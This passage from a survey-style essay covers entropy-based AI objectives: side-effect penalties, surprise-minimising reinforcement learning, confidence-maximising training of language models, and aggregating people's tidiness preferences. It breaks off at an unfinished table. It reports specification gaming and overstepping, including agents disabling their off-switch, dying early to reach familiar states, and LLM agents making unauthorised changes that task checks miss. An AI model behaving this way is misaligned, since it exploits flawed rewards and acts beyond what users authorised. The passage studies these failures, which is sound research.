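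Under the converse claim, very many things have goals. Cups of tea that start at different temperatures all end at the temperature of the kitchen, so a cup of tea would have the goal of cooling down. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough, and adds that people ascribe purposes only where doing so helps them predict with little effort. The criterion also assigns the goal to the gas, although most people would say that the demon has it. Neither objection removes the dependence on a boundary. Whether entropy falls inside a given boundary is a matter of fact, but the answer for the same events depends on where the boundary is drawn.

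An AI system whose objective covers only the area inside a boundary can meet it by moving disorder outside. Suppose six garments lie on a bedroom floor, and each could be in any of eight places without changing how the owner would describe the room. There are then 8⁶ possible arrangements, which is 18 bits of disorder. A robot could put every garment in its own drawer in half an hour, or throw them all into the corridor in a minute. Both plans reduce the bedroom's disorder to zero bits, so an objective that covers only the bedroom scores them equally, and any added reward for speed favours the corridor.

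If the specifier moves the boundary outwards to include the corridor, the robot can put the clothes in the stairwell instead, and it also has a reason to rearrange the neighbour's bicycle. The specifier wants lower entropy inside the boundary and as little change as possible outside it. Researchers usually pursue the second aim by subtracting a *side-effect penalty* from the task reward.

### A list of world variables

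Such a penalty can't count every change. As Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out, everything an AI does or fails to do shifts particles across the whole future, and it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. They therefore begin with an explicit coarse-graining. The AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

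where u is the task, R is the penalty and μ sets the penalty's weight. To define R, the designers draw up a list of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds w count as alike if every variable on the list has the same value in both. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world w, X is the event that the AI is switched on and ¬X the event that it is not, one version of the penalty is

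$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\big| .$$

Using probabilities keeps the AI from being penalized for accidents that nobody could foresee. If it serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election, it may change the winner, but it hardly changes the probability of each result.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula can give a large effect a tiny R when the list is long, though they hope that a long and varied list makes it impossible to gain great power without disturbing something on it. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of entries. Suppose the list's only entry records whether a certain forest is standing. The forest is certain to stand without the AI and to fall with it, so R is 1. Now add 20 weather readings, each as likely to be high as low whatever the AI does. Every combination of readings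 has a probability of about one in a million, so R drops to about one in a million, though the forest still falls. Half the sum of the differences over all combinations would be 1 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of their formula could work.

They ran no experiments. They describe a difficulty in setting μ. Designers could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI acts. But there may be no safe range, because the AI could do nothing through a million reductions and then behave dangerously after the next. The designers also have to choose what goes on the list. It must leave out anything tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, and it won't protect a neighbour's bicycle unless it includes bicycles or something that depends on them.

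### States that remain within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to avoid listing features in advance. They penalise an agent for losing access to states of the world. Let ρ(s, x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x:

$$\rho(s,x) = \max_{\text{policies}} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

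where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, ρ is simply the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline state s′:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(\rho(s',x)-\rho(s,x),\,0\big),$$

where S is the set of all states. It is the average loss of reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on small grids, each designed to elicit a particular mistake. In one, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, failed there because every push counts as irreversible and receives the maximum penalty. Relative reachability did nearly as well as possible because it penalizes pushing the box into a corner more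 than pushing it aside, since a cornered box makes more states unreachable.

The other grids test the choice of baseline. In one, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten it. In another, a belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, agents with discounting collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, as it would have without them. A *stepwise* baseline, in which the agent skips only its latest action, avoided both mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty weight on each grid using a performance score hidden from the agent, so these results show that the right weight can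 produce good behaviour, but not that a designer would find it without that score.

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the penalty depends on how finely the designer describes each object. Suppose a room contains a whole vase and an unburnt candle. Breaking the vase and burning the candle are both irreversible, and γ is 1. One designer records nine positions for a whole vase and one state for a broken vase. Another records one state for a whole vase and nine arrangements of its fragments, and the robot can sweep the fragments from any arrangement into any other. Both descriptions have 20 states, because the candle can be burnt or unburnt in each of the ten vase states.

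| Action | Positions of the whole vase recorded | Arrangements of the fragments recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 18 of 20 states lost, penalty 0.9 | 2 of 20 states lost, penalty 0.1 |
| Burn the candle | 10 of 20 states lost, penalty 0.5 | 10 of 20 states lost, penalty 0.5 |

A robot that has to do one or the other burns the candle under the first description and breaks the vase under the second.

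Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, which an agent might learn from human feedback. They also suggest using a few representative states instead of the full set, because comparing all pairs is impractical in anything larger than a grid. The choice of weights or representatives determines what counts as a side effect.

### Goals that remain attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable goals, in a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to the real task. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

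$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off increases what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this.

The test used five grids, each with a different side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. An agent that planned with a perfect model of the grid avoided all five side effects. A version that learned without a model still disabled the switch, and an ordinary learning agent failed on the crate, the person and the switch. Relative reachability, in an earlier form without the stepwise baseline,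 failed on the switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their baseline and their penalty on gains, so the comparison is stronger evidence for those two choices than for using goals instead of states.

Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random value between 0 and 1. Five goals were enough, which suggests that an action that damages one goal tends to damage many. But random goals depend on how the designer describes the states. If that description records more positions for the vase, the goals have more ways to depend on the vase.

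The penalty also measures the agent's abilities rather than people's. If the auxiliary goals are to fetch each medicine, the pharmacy robot can tip the shelves onto the floor at almost no penalty, because it can still find the medicines by their radio tags. The pharmacist, however, needs the shelves.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die by fixed rules. Random goals over so many states would take far too long to learn, so they had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each of its observations into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward. In effect, the network partitioned the observations, grouping together those with the same number.

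The agent earned its reward by building grey cells or removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Equal |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
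| Build grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a penalty that isn't defined in terms of green cells, although Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on. The choice of representation made a large difference. A random projection of the screen, used in place of the trained network, reduced side effects little on most tasks but by 48% on the one with yellow cells. A network that encoded the screen with more numbers usually led to more side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder to learn. On two tasks, a plain penalty for every changed cell protected the green cells better than the learned goal did, but the agent received somewhat less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this plain penalty wandered about and usually received no reward.

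### Permitted changes for software agents

Researchers have mostly examined the side effects of agents built on language models when evaluating finished agents, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. Some work does apply side-effect penalties to these agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours for one another may harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, an explicit penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less.

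Software offers another option, because it can log every change an agent makes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping. The baseline is therefore what the user permitted rather than what would have happened without the agent.

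Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, and a test of task success alone would have missed these changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls the corresponding failure "harmful success". However, much of the 12.8% comes from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where any change the agent makes before asking for clarification counts as damage. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs is 4.1%.

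*Task Success Is Not Enough* presents its boundary as a default that people can audit, not as the correct one. The boundary is also coarse, because the log identifies each change by the tool, the action, the object, the fields altered and whether outsiders can see it, but not by the new contents of the fields. The check therefore can't distinguish a courteous reply to the right customer from an insulting one.

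When developers also use such checks as training rewards, a gap in them affects what agents learn. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, added an unrequested change to correct solutions of tasks from two benchmarks. In one AppWorld task, the agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The benchmark's tests also passed a run that sent one coworker the same payment request twice, and three published training methods would give that run full reward. In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, a check after submission passed all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checking code, so the results don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

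Requiring exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owed money closed the gap in the dinner task without rejecting any correct run. But someone still has to decide which changes matter when checking that nothing else changed. Abrich ignores record numbers and timestamps because even a perfect run changes them without being asked to.

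## Using the AI's own uncertainty as the measure

With a side-effect penalty or a log of permitted changes, a designer must specify what matters. Some researchers have instead trained systems to reduce their own uncertainty. The entropy is calculated from the learner's own probabilities, and the learner is rewarded for lowering it. The designer no longer has to list the orderly states, but still chooses what the learner observes and what kind of model it fits to them.

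### Rewarding an agent for familiar states

The idea comes partly from neuroscience. Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that living things survive by keeping themselves in states that they find unsurprising. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, which they revised in 2021, turned this into a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour (its *policy*) to collect more reward. Most earlier methods that did without a task reward had paid the agent for novelty. SMiRL, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", pays it for familiarity:

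$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t, and $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a probability model fitted to the states that the agent has visited so far in the episode. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes the state, the model's parameters θ and the number of steps so far, and then acts.
2. The world moves to a new state. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave this state beforehand.
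3. The program adds the state to the episode's record and refits the model.
4. After a batch of experience, a standard learning algorithm updates the policy. Each new episode starts with an empty record.

The agent has to see θ because the same state earns different rewards at different times. It can also take the model into account when it plans, accepting some surprise now to make later states familiar. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter and then stays inside, away from the weather.

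The average surprise is never lower than the entropy of the states the agent visits, and equals it only if the model is accurate. In Tetris, the model treats each of the board's 40 cells separately and records only how often each one has been filled. Suppose an agent alternated between two patterns, each with blocks exactly where the other has gaps. The board would have 1 bit of entropy, but every cell would be filled half the time, so the average surprise under the model would be 40 bits. An agent trained with this model would avoid the alternation, even though a better model could predict it perfectly.

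The agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly on a small board without any task reward, and did as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Agents trained with two novelty-seeking methods built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff, kept its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it, and jumped forward to stay longer on a moving treadmill.

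Berseth and colleagues had to change the games before this worked. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible because a new episode put them back in a familiar starting position, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by quickly piling its pieces into one tower and losing, so the researchers made the board reset after a loss without ending the episode. The agents received no reward for survival, but these changes removed the ways of dying that the entropy reward favoured. The humanoid results depend less on such changes. With fixed-length episodes, the agents still fell less often from the cliff and the pedestal, though the treadmill proved difficult.

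### Where lowering entropy teaches anything

Berseth and colleagues also proposed a test of whether an environment suits the method. They measured the difference in entropy between a surprise minimiser and an agent acting at random, did the same for a novelty seeker, and added the two differences.

| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
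| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A strongly negative sum means that the world becomes disordered on its own and that skilled action can reduce the disorder. Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do well in such environments, and they chose the first three for this property. They expect it to do poorly in most Atari games, which are the last six rows. In River Raid, both agents moved the entropy in the wrong direction, so the minimiser failed even by its own measure. The figures depend on how each environment's state is described, so their signs are more informative than their relative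 sizes across rows.

A negative sum shows that an agent can lower the entropy, but not that anyone would want it to. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to maximize its score in a simplified Space Invaders. It reached about the same entropy as one that pressed buttons at random. Playing that game well hardly changes the entropy, so an entropy reward gives little guidance about how to play.

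### Checkerboards and the choice of state

The record of visited states can be filled in advance. Berseth and colleagues filled it with pictures of a Tetris board they wanted, either a solid box of blocks or a checkerboard, and the agent then built that pattern. The evidence is a few frames of play rather than a success rate.

If the seeded model gives each of the 16 cells in the bottom four rows a probability of 0.9 of matching the checkerboard, a perfect checkerboard scores 16 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ −2.4 bits. Empty rows match in only half the cells and score −27.8 bits. If the model had instead seen mostly empty rows and gave each cell a probability of 0.9 of being empty, the two scores would be swapped. Under the same formula, an agent with the second model clears the rows, while an agent with the first fills them with a checkerboard, which can never complete a row.

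Seeding works because a fixed model, like any code, amounts to a utility function, here log p(s), so whoever writes the model chooses the goal. In ordinary SMiRL, the agent learns most of the model from its own history. If the agent is in a bedroom where clothes have covered the floor since the episode began, the model will assign high probability to clothes on the floor. Tidying them away would lower the agent's reward until the tidy room became familiar, and an owner who picked up a shirt would increase the agent's surprise.

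Berseth and colleagues say that the agent's behaviour is "strongly influenced by the choice of state representation", since including or excluding kinds of observation changes what surprises it. A robot has a reason to close the window if it records street noise, but not if it records only the view from the ceiling. For the humanoid, the reward adds up a separate term for each joint angle and velocity, so entering the same reading twice would double its influence. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers might take advantage of this by choosing observations to specify tasks instead of writing rewards. Choosing observations would still specify an objective, but its consequences would be harder to foresee.

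They also had a neural network learn a compressed description of the state and measured surprise using that description. Agents then learned faster in one Doom task and on the cliff and treadmill. But the network kept training between episodes, so the same screen could earn a different reward later. This did no harm in their tests, which scored the agents on damage and falls. But someone who saw only the entropy could not tell whether the agent had improved or the description had changed.

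### The dark room

An agent can avoid surprise by going somewhere dark and quiet and staying there. Critics of Friston's principle call this the *dark-room problem*. Hugessen and colleagues showed an example of it in a maze where nothing moves except the agent. Their surprise minimiser stood still, while a surprise maximiser explored and found the goal.

Defenders of the free-energy principle reply that an animal's model starts with the expectation of being fed and warm, so hunger in a dark room surprises the animal. This explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it puts the animal's needs into the model, just as the researchers put the checkerboard into theirs. Some related learning methods do this openly, as Berseth and colleagues note, by encoding the task's reward as a prior distribution over states.

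Berseth and colleagues answer instead that realistic environments are unstable. Weather, other agents and falling objects keep disturbing a passive agent, so it has to learn skills to keep its surroundings stable. Their Haunted House test supports this up to a point. Enemies chase the agent, and a room they cannot enter lies behind doors whose positions change. The agent learned to search for the doors, even though searching meant more surprise at first, because it led to less surprise later. However, it explored too little to find the room until it was given an extra reward for visiting new places. The agent also succeeded by reaching a quiet room and staying there. People approve of this because the enemies are outside, but escaping enemies is not part of the entropy reward.

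Hugessen and colleagues tried an agent that can switch goals. Before each episode, a selection algorithm decides whether to reward the agent for low surprise or for high surprise. Afterwards, it receives the feedback

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|,$$

where H is the entropy of the states visited and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the figure for an agent acting at random. If random play gives 100 units, a minimiser reaches 60 and a maximiser 115, the scores are 0.40 and 0.15, and the algorithm comes to favour minimising. The reasoning is that an agent that ends up far from random play must be controlling something.

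The switching agent explored the maze, where it chose high surprise, and survived in Tetris, where it chose low surprise. In simplified versions of two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, it also did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In three other Atari games, the score was only weakly related to entropy.

The feedback leaves out what people want the agent to do, as a game about catching butterflies shows. The butterflies move at random, so catching them lowers the entropy. On a large map with few butterflies, random play catches hardly any, and the switching agent learned to catch more than half. On a small map, where random play already catches most of them, the agent settled on high surprise and learned to avoid them. It did the same on a large map with many butterflies. At intermediate densities it went back and forth. The rule finds the direction in which the agent has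 the most influence, and the number of butterflies can reverse that direction even if people still want the same thing.

### Language models trained to be confident

SMiRL scores its model's predictions against states that actually occur. Since 2025, researchers have applied a similar idea to language models with nothing outside the model to check it. A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it has a probability distribution over the next token. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward the model for making these distributions less spread out:

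$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t),$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and $H(p_t)$ is the Shannon entropy at step t. The reward doesn't use the correct answer. It relies on the hope that a capable model is more often right when it is confident.

Training often had the hoped-for effect on mathematics and science questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered correctly after training with different rewards.

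| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | AIME 2024 (harder competition) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 50.2 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 27.0 | 57.7 |

A third of the average gain appears even when the reward is a coin toss, so only the other two thirds are evidence for the entropy reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, except on GSM8K, though they didn't train on the answers. This is fair for their purpose, which was to adapt a model to the questions it is given, but the gains may be smaller on new questions.

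In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used separate training questions and still found that training for low entropy alone could match or beat standard methods trained on 60,000 labelled examples. They stopped training early, based on results on a validation set. Gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because it was weaker at mathematics to begin with. They found no gain on a test of reasoning about individual people's values, and they warn that confidence is a poor guide to quality in such tasks. This seriously limits the use of low entropy as a reward for teaching an AI what people want.

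The training seems to bring out abilities that the model already has. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports substantial gains from about ten training steps on a single unlabelled question, and one question without an answer can't teach much mathematics. To check that the gains didn't depend on the model having already seen the test questions, the researchers trained a model from scratch on data with those questions removed.

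Low entropy may not have caused all these gains. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, investigates an earlier finding that *raising* entropy, with no other reward, improved a small Qwen model's MATH500 result by about 25 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that training on high entropy alone eventually collapses. Still, if raising or lowering entropy can help at first, an early improvement is weak evidence that less uncertainty means better reasoning.

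### From better formatting to confident error

Longer training usually undid the improvement. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models with three rewards for confidence and tested them every 20 steps. One reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far the next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

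| Model, reward and test | Start | 20 steps | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty, MATH500 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, token entropy, MATH500 | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty, MATH500 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty, MATH500 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
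| Qwen3-4B, token entropy, MATH500 | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy, AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 30.8 |

The model with extensive mathematical training kept improving. The instruction-tuned model, which was more confident at the start, got worse throughout. The last two rows come from the same training run, in which the model improved on the easier test but got worse on the harder one. Entropy fell whether scores rose or fell, so the researchers could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

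For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhang and colleagues counted right answers separately from properly formatted ones. In the first 20 steps, answers that were both right and properly formatted rose from 260 to 288, but right answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the whole gain was in formatting. After 40 steps, the total of right answers was down to 261, according to the paper's breakdown. (The paper gives 235 as the total, apparently because the right and wrong totals were swapped, since 261 fits the reported accuracy.) Prabhudesai and colleagues had considered whether formatting explained their own results, and found that their reward usually beat one for formatting alone. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models, and the possible gain from formatting depends on the model.

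One of the test problems asks for the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer, −13x + 3, but kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it gave the right answer concisely. After 80 steps, it simplified every term correctly, but then added 5 − 12 + 7 − 8 − 5 to get −5 instead of −13 and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which tend to come at points of high entropy, became rarer during training. The training removed needless doubt at first, but later it also removed doubt that might have caught the mistake.

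Models can also lower the measured entropy without becoming more certain of their answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards of this kind, and all of them eventually led to collapse however the researchers tuned them, though in different ways. Rewards that average the entropy over tokens produced repetitive text, because predictable tokens lower the average. For example, if a model adds 300 tokens of repetition at 0.02 bits each to a 100-token answer with an average entropy of 0.5 bits, the average drops to 0.14 bits, though the original answer is as uncertain as before. Rewards based on the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each further token can only lower that probability. According to *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), rewards for confidence push models towards formulaic text in writing tasks.

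*Two is better than one* (2026) calls uncontrolled entropy minimisation the main driver of collapse, and cites a model that gave the same output for every input. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tests a possible remedy, a bonus for variety across questions, on a small network. The bonus kept the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers were confident and evenly balanced, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task. A model would behave similarly if it answered "yes" to every question with an even number of words and "no" to the rest.

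The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for the entropy reward to be informative. The model must already assign good solutions a useful share of its probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. The second condition can stop holding during training, as it did for the polynomial. Checking either condition requires some known correct answers, so the method can reduce the need for outside judgement but not remove it.

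### Grouping answers by meaning

Token entropy treats every difference in wording as uncertainty. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same thing. One samples several answers to a question x, sorts them into groups c, and takes the Shannon entropy of the groups' probabilities,

$$P(c) = \sum_{y\in c}\pi(y\mid x),$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The groups are macrostates, and the exact wordings are the microstates inside them.

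Suppose someone asks how often to take a medicine. Model A gives four answers with equal probability: "Twice a day", "Two times daily", "Every twelve hours" and "Morning and evening". Model B says "Twice a day" half the time and "Once a day" the other half. The first word of each answer determines the rest, so the token entropies along the answer add up to 2 bits for A and 1 bit for B. If all four of A's answers are treated as having the same meaning, A's semantic entropy is 0 bits and B's is 1 bit.

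| Measure | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total token entropy | 2 bits | 1 bit | B |
| Semantic entropy, all four of A's answers alike | 0 bits | 1 bit | A |
| Semantic entropy, exact timing counts | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | B |

Semantic entropy is the better measure here because all of A's uncertainty is about wording, while B's is all about the dose and B might give a patient half of it. By the branching rule, the total token entropy also includes the uncertainty within each group of answers with the same meaning.

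Grouping the answers differently can reverse the preference again, as the last row shows. For some drugs, "every twelve hours" and "morning and evening" are different instructions, because breakfast and dinner may be only ten hours apart. A pharmacist who cares about the interval would put A's answers into three groups, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, which makes A's semantic entropy higher than B's. Someone has to decide which differences in meaning matter, or leave that to the program that sorts the answers.

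Mathematical answers are easy to group, because two solutions that end in the same number can count as alike. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* trained models to lower their semantic entropy on unlabelled questions. One model's accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent, and another's on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 32.1 to 50.1 per cent. But grouping does not protect against confident error. A model that always says "Once a day", whatever the prescription, has zero entropy under every grouping.

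### Reducing uncertainty between agents

A machine whose only objective is to reduce its own uncertainty can become confident in false beliefs. Spizzirri proposed in 2025 to align agents by reducing their *mutual* uncertainty, which can be defined simply as the sum of the machine's uncertainty about the person and the person's uncertainty about the machine.

In a simple example, a resident wants one of four dishes each evening, all equally likely, and her robot cook seems to her equally likely to make any of the four. The robot has 2 bits of uncertainty about what she wants, and she has 2 bits about what it will cook, for a total of 4. If the robot asks her every afternoon what she wants and then cooks it, the total falls to zero. Unlike the entropy of the robot's own answers, this total rewards asking and explaining.

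If uncertainty is measured by the robot's own confidence, the robot can become convinced that she always wants rice and score zero without asking. To prevent this, the specifier can penalize confident errors by scoring the robot's predictions against what she actually chooses, as SMiRL does with states. A robot that gives rice a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other dishes incurs 8.2 bits of surprise when she chooses soup.

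Scoring against her choices, however, gives the robot a reason to influence them. If it throws out everything in the kitchen except the rice, she will choose rice, both will know it, and the total will again be zero. This is the dark room problem again, but now the resident's surroundings are restricted too. Two parties can also predict each other without agreeing, as when a shopkeeper and a regular thief each know exactly what the other will do.

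The specifier could try to exclude the empty kitchen by rewarding information instead of low uncertainty. Let X be her choice and K what the robot knows when it predicts. The information that K gives about X is

$$I(X;K) = H(X) - H(X\mid K).$$

Asking her gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and leaving her only rice gives 0 − 0 = 0, so the robot now has a reason to keep her options open. But the robot can also raise the score by asking whether she wants her dinner on a white plate or a blue one. If she picks each equally often, the information rises to 3 bits, as much as if the robot had doubled the number of dishes. To prevent that, the specifier has to say that dinners on different plates count as the same.

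## Using people's judgements of order

The resident could tell the robot cook whether the colour of her plate matters. Similarly, a specifier can take the whole partition from the people a machine serves, instead of deriving it from physics, a computer program or the machine's own uncertainty. Researchers have tried this mostly with household tidying, where a robot learns from people where things belong. People can usually say where they want things in their own homes, but answers vary from person to person, and one person's answers are not always consistent.

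### Two people and one set of shelves

Ann and Bob share a kitchen, and each owns a cup and a plate. Ann wants cups with cups and plates with plates. Bob wants each person's things kept together. One simple measure of untidiness is how mixed the shelves are. For a feature such as kind or owner, take the Shannon entropy of that feature among the objects on each shelf, then average over the shelves in proportion to how many objects they hold:

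$$M = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,H_s .$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of objects on shelf s, N is the total, and $H_s$ is the entropy on that shelf. A shelf with a cup and a plate has 1 bit of mixture by kind, and a shelf with two cups has none.

| Arrangement | By kind | By owner | Average | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups on one shelf, plates on the other | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann's things on one shelf, Bob's on the other | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
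| Ann's cup with Bob's plate, Bob's cup with Ann's plate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's plate alone, the other three together | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One object on each of four shelves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two shelves, both ways of sorting average 0.5 bits, so averaging doesn't favour either. Giving Bob's measure slightly more weight would favour sorting by owner, but whoever sets the weights would then be deciding the dispute. Averaging also assumes that a bit of mixture bothers Ann as much as it bothers Bob. A specifier who wants to protect whoever is worse off could minimise the larger of Ann's and Bob's figures, but that would put three objects together and the fourth by itself, which neither of them asked for.

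With four shelves, the robot can put one object on each. No shelf then holds a mixture, so the arrangement scores zero by kind, by owner and by any other feature. Ann and Bob may still not call it tidy, because the measure penalises putting unlike things together but not keeping like things apart. The specifier could add a penalty for each shelf in use and have the robot minimise the average plus this penalty. If the penalty is between 0.25 and 0.5 bits per shelf, the robot will choose one of the two sorted arrangements, though no penalty favours Ann's over Bob's. A lower penalty leaves the objects spread out, and a higher one makes the robot put all four on a single shelf.

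If the robot avoids making anyone's figure worse, the outcome can depend on where it starts and which exchange it considers first. From the arrangement in the third row, exchanging the two plates sorts the objects by owner, and exchanging Bob's cup with his plate sorts them by kind. Either exchange lowers one person's figure to zero and leaves the other's at 1 bit, so the robot could make either. Switching to the other sorted arrangement afterwards would raise somebody's figure, so the robot would keep the one it reached first.

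### Aggregating people who disagree

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, found a real version of this dispute. They used a web-based simulator to collect tidy arrangements from 75 people for a dining table, an office desk and two abstract scenes. In the abstract scenes, people had to divide coloured shapes into two lines, and one cluster of users sorted them by colour while another sorted them by shape.

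Kapelyukh and Johns trained a neural network called NeatNet on the scenes of 67 users. One part of the network compresses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, the *preference vector*, and another part uses it to predict where that person would put each object. The other eight users gave the network their own arrangements and then rated the tidiness of several methods' arrangements from 0 to 10. The table gives the average scores for each pair of scenes.

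| Where the arrangement came from | Abstract scenes | Dining table and desk |
|---|---|---|
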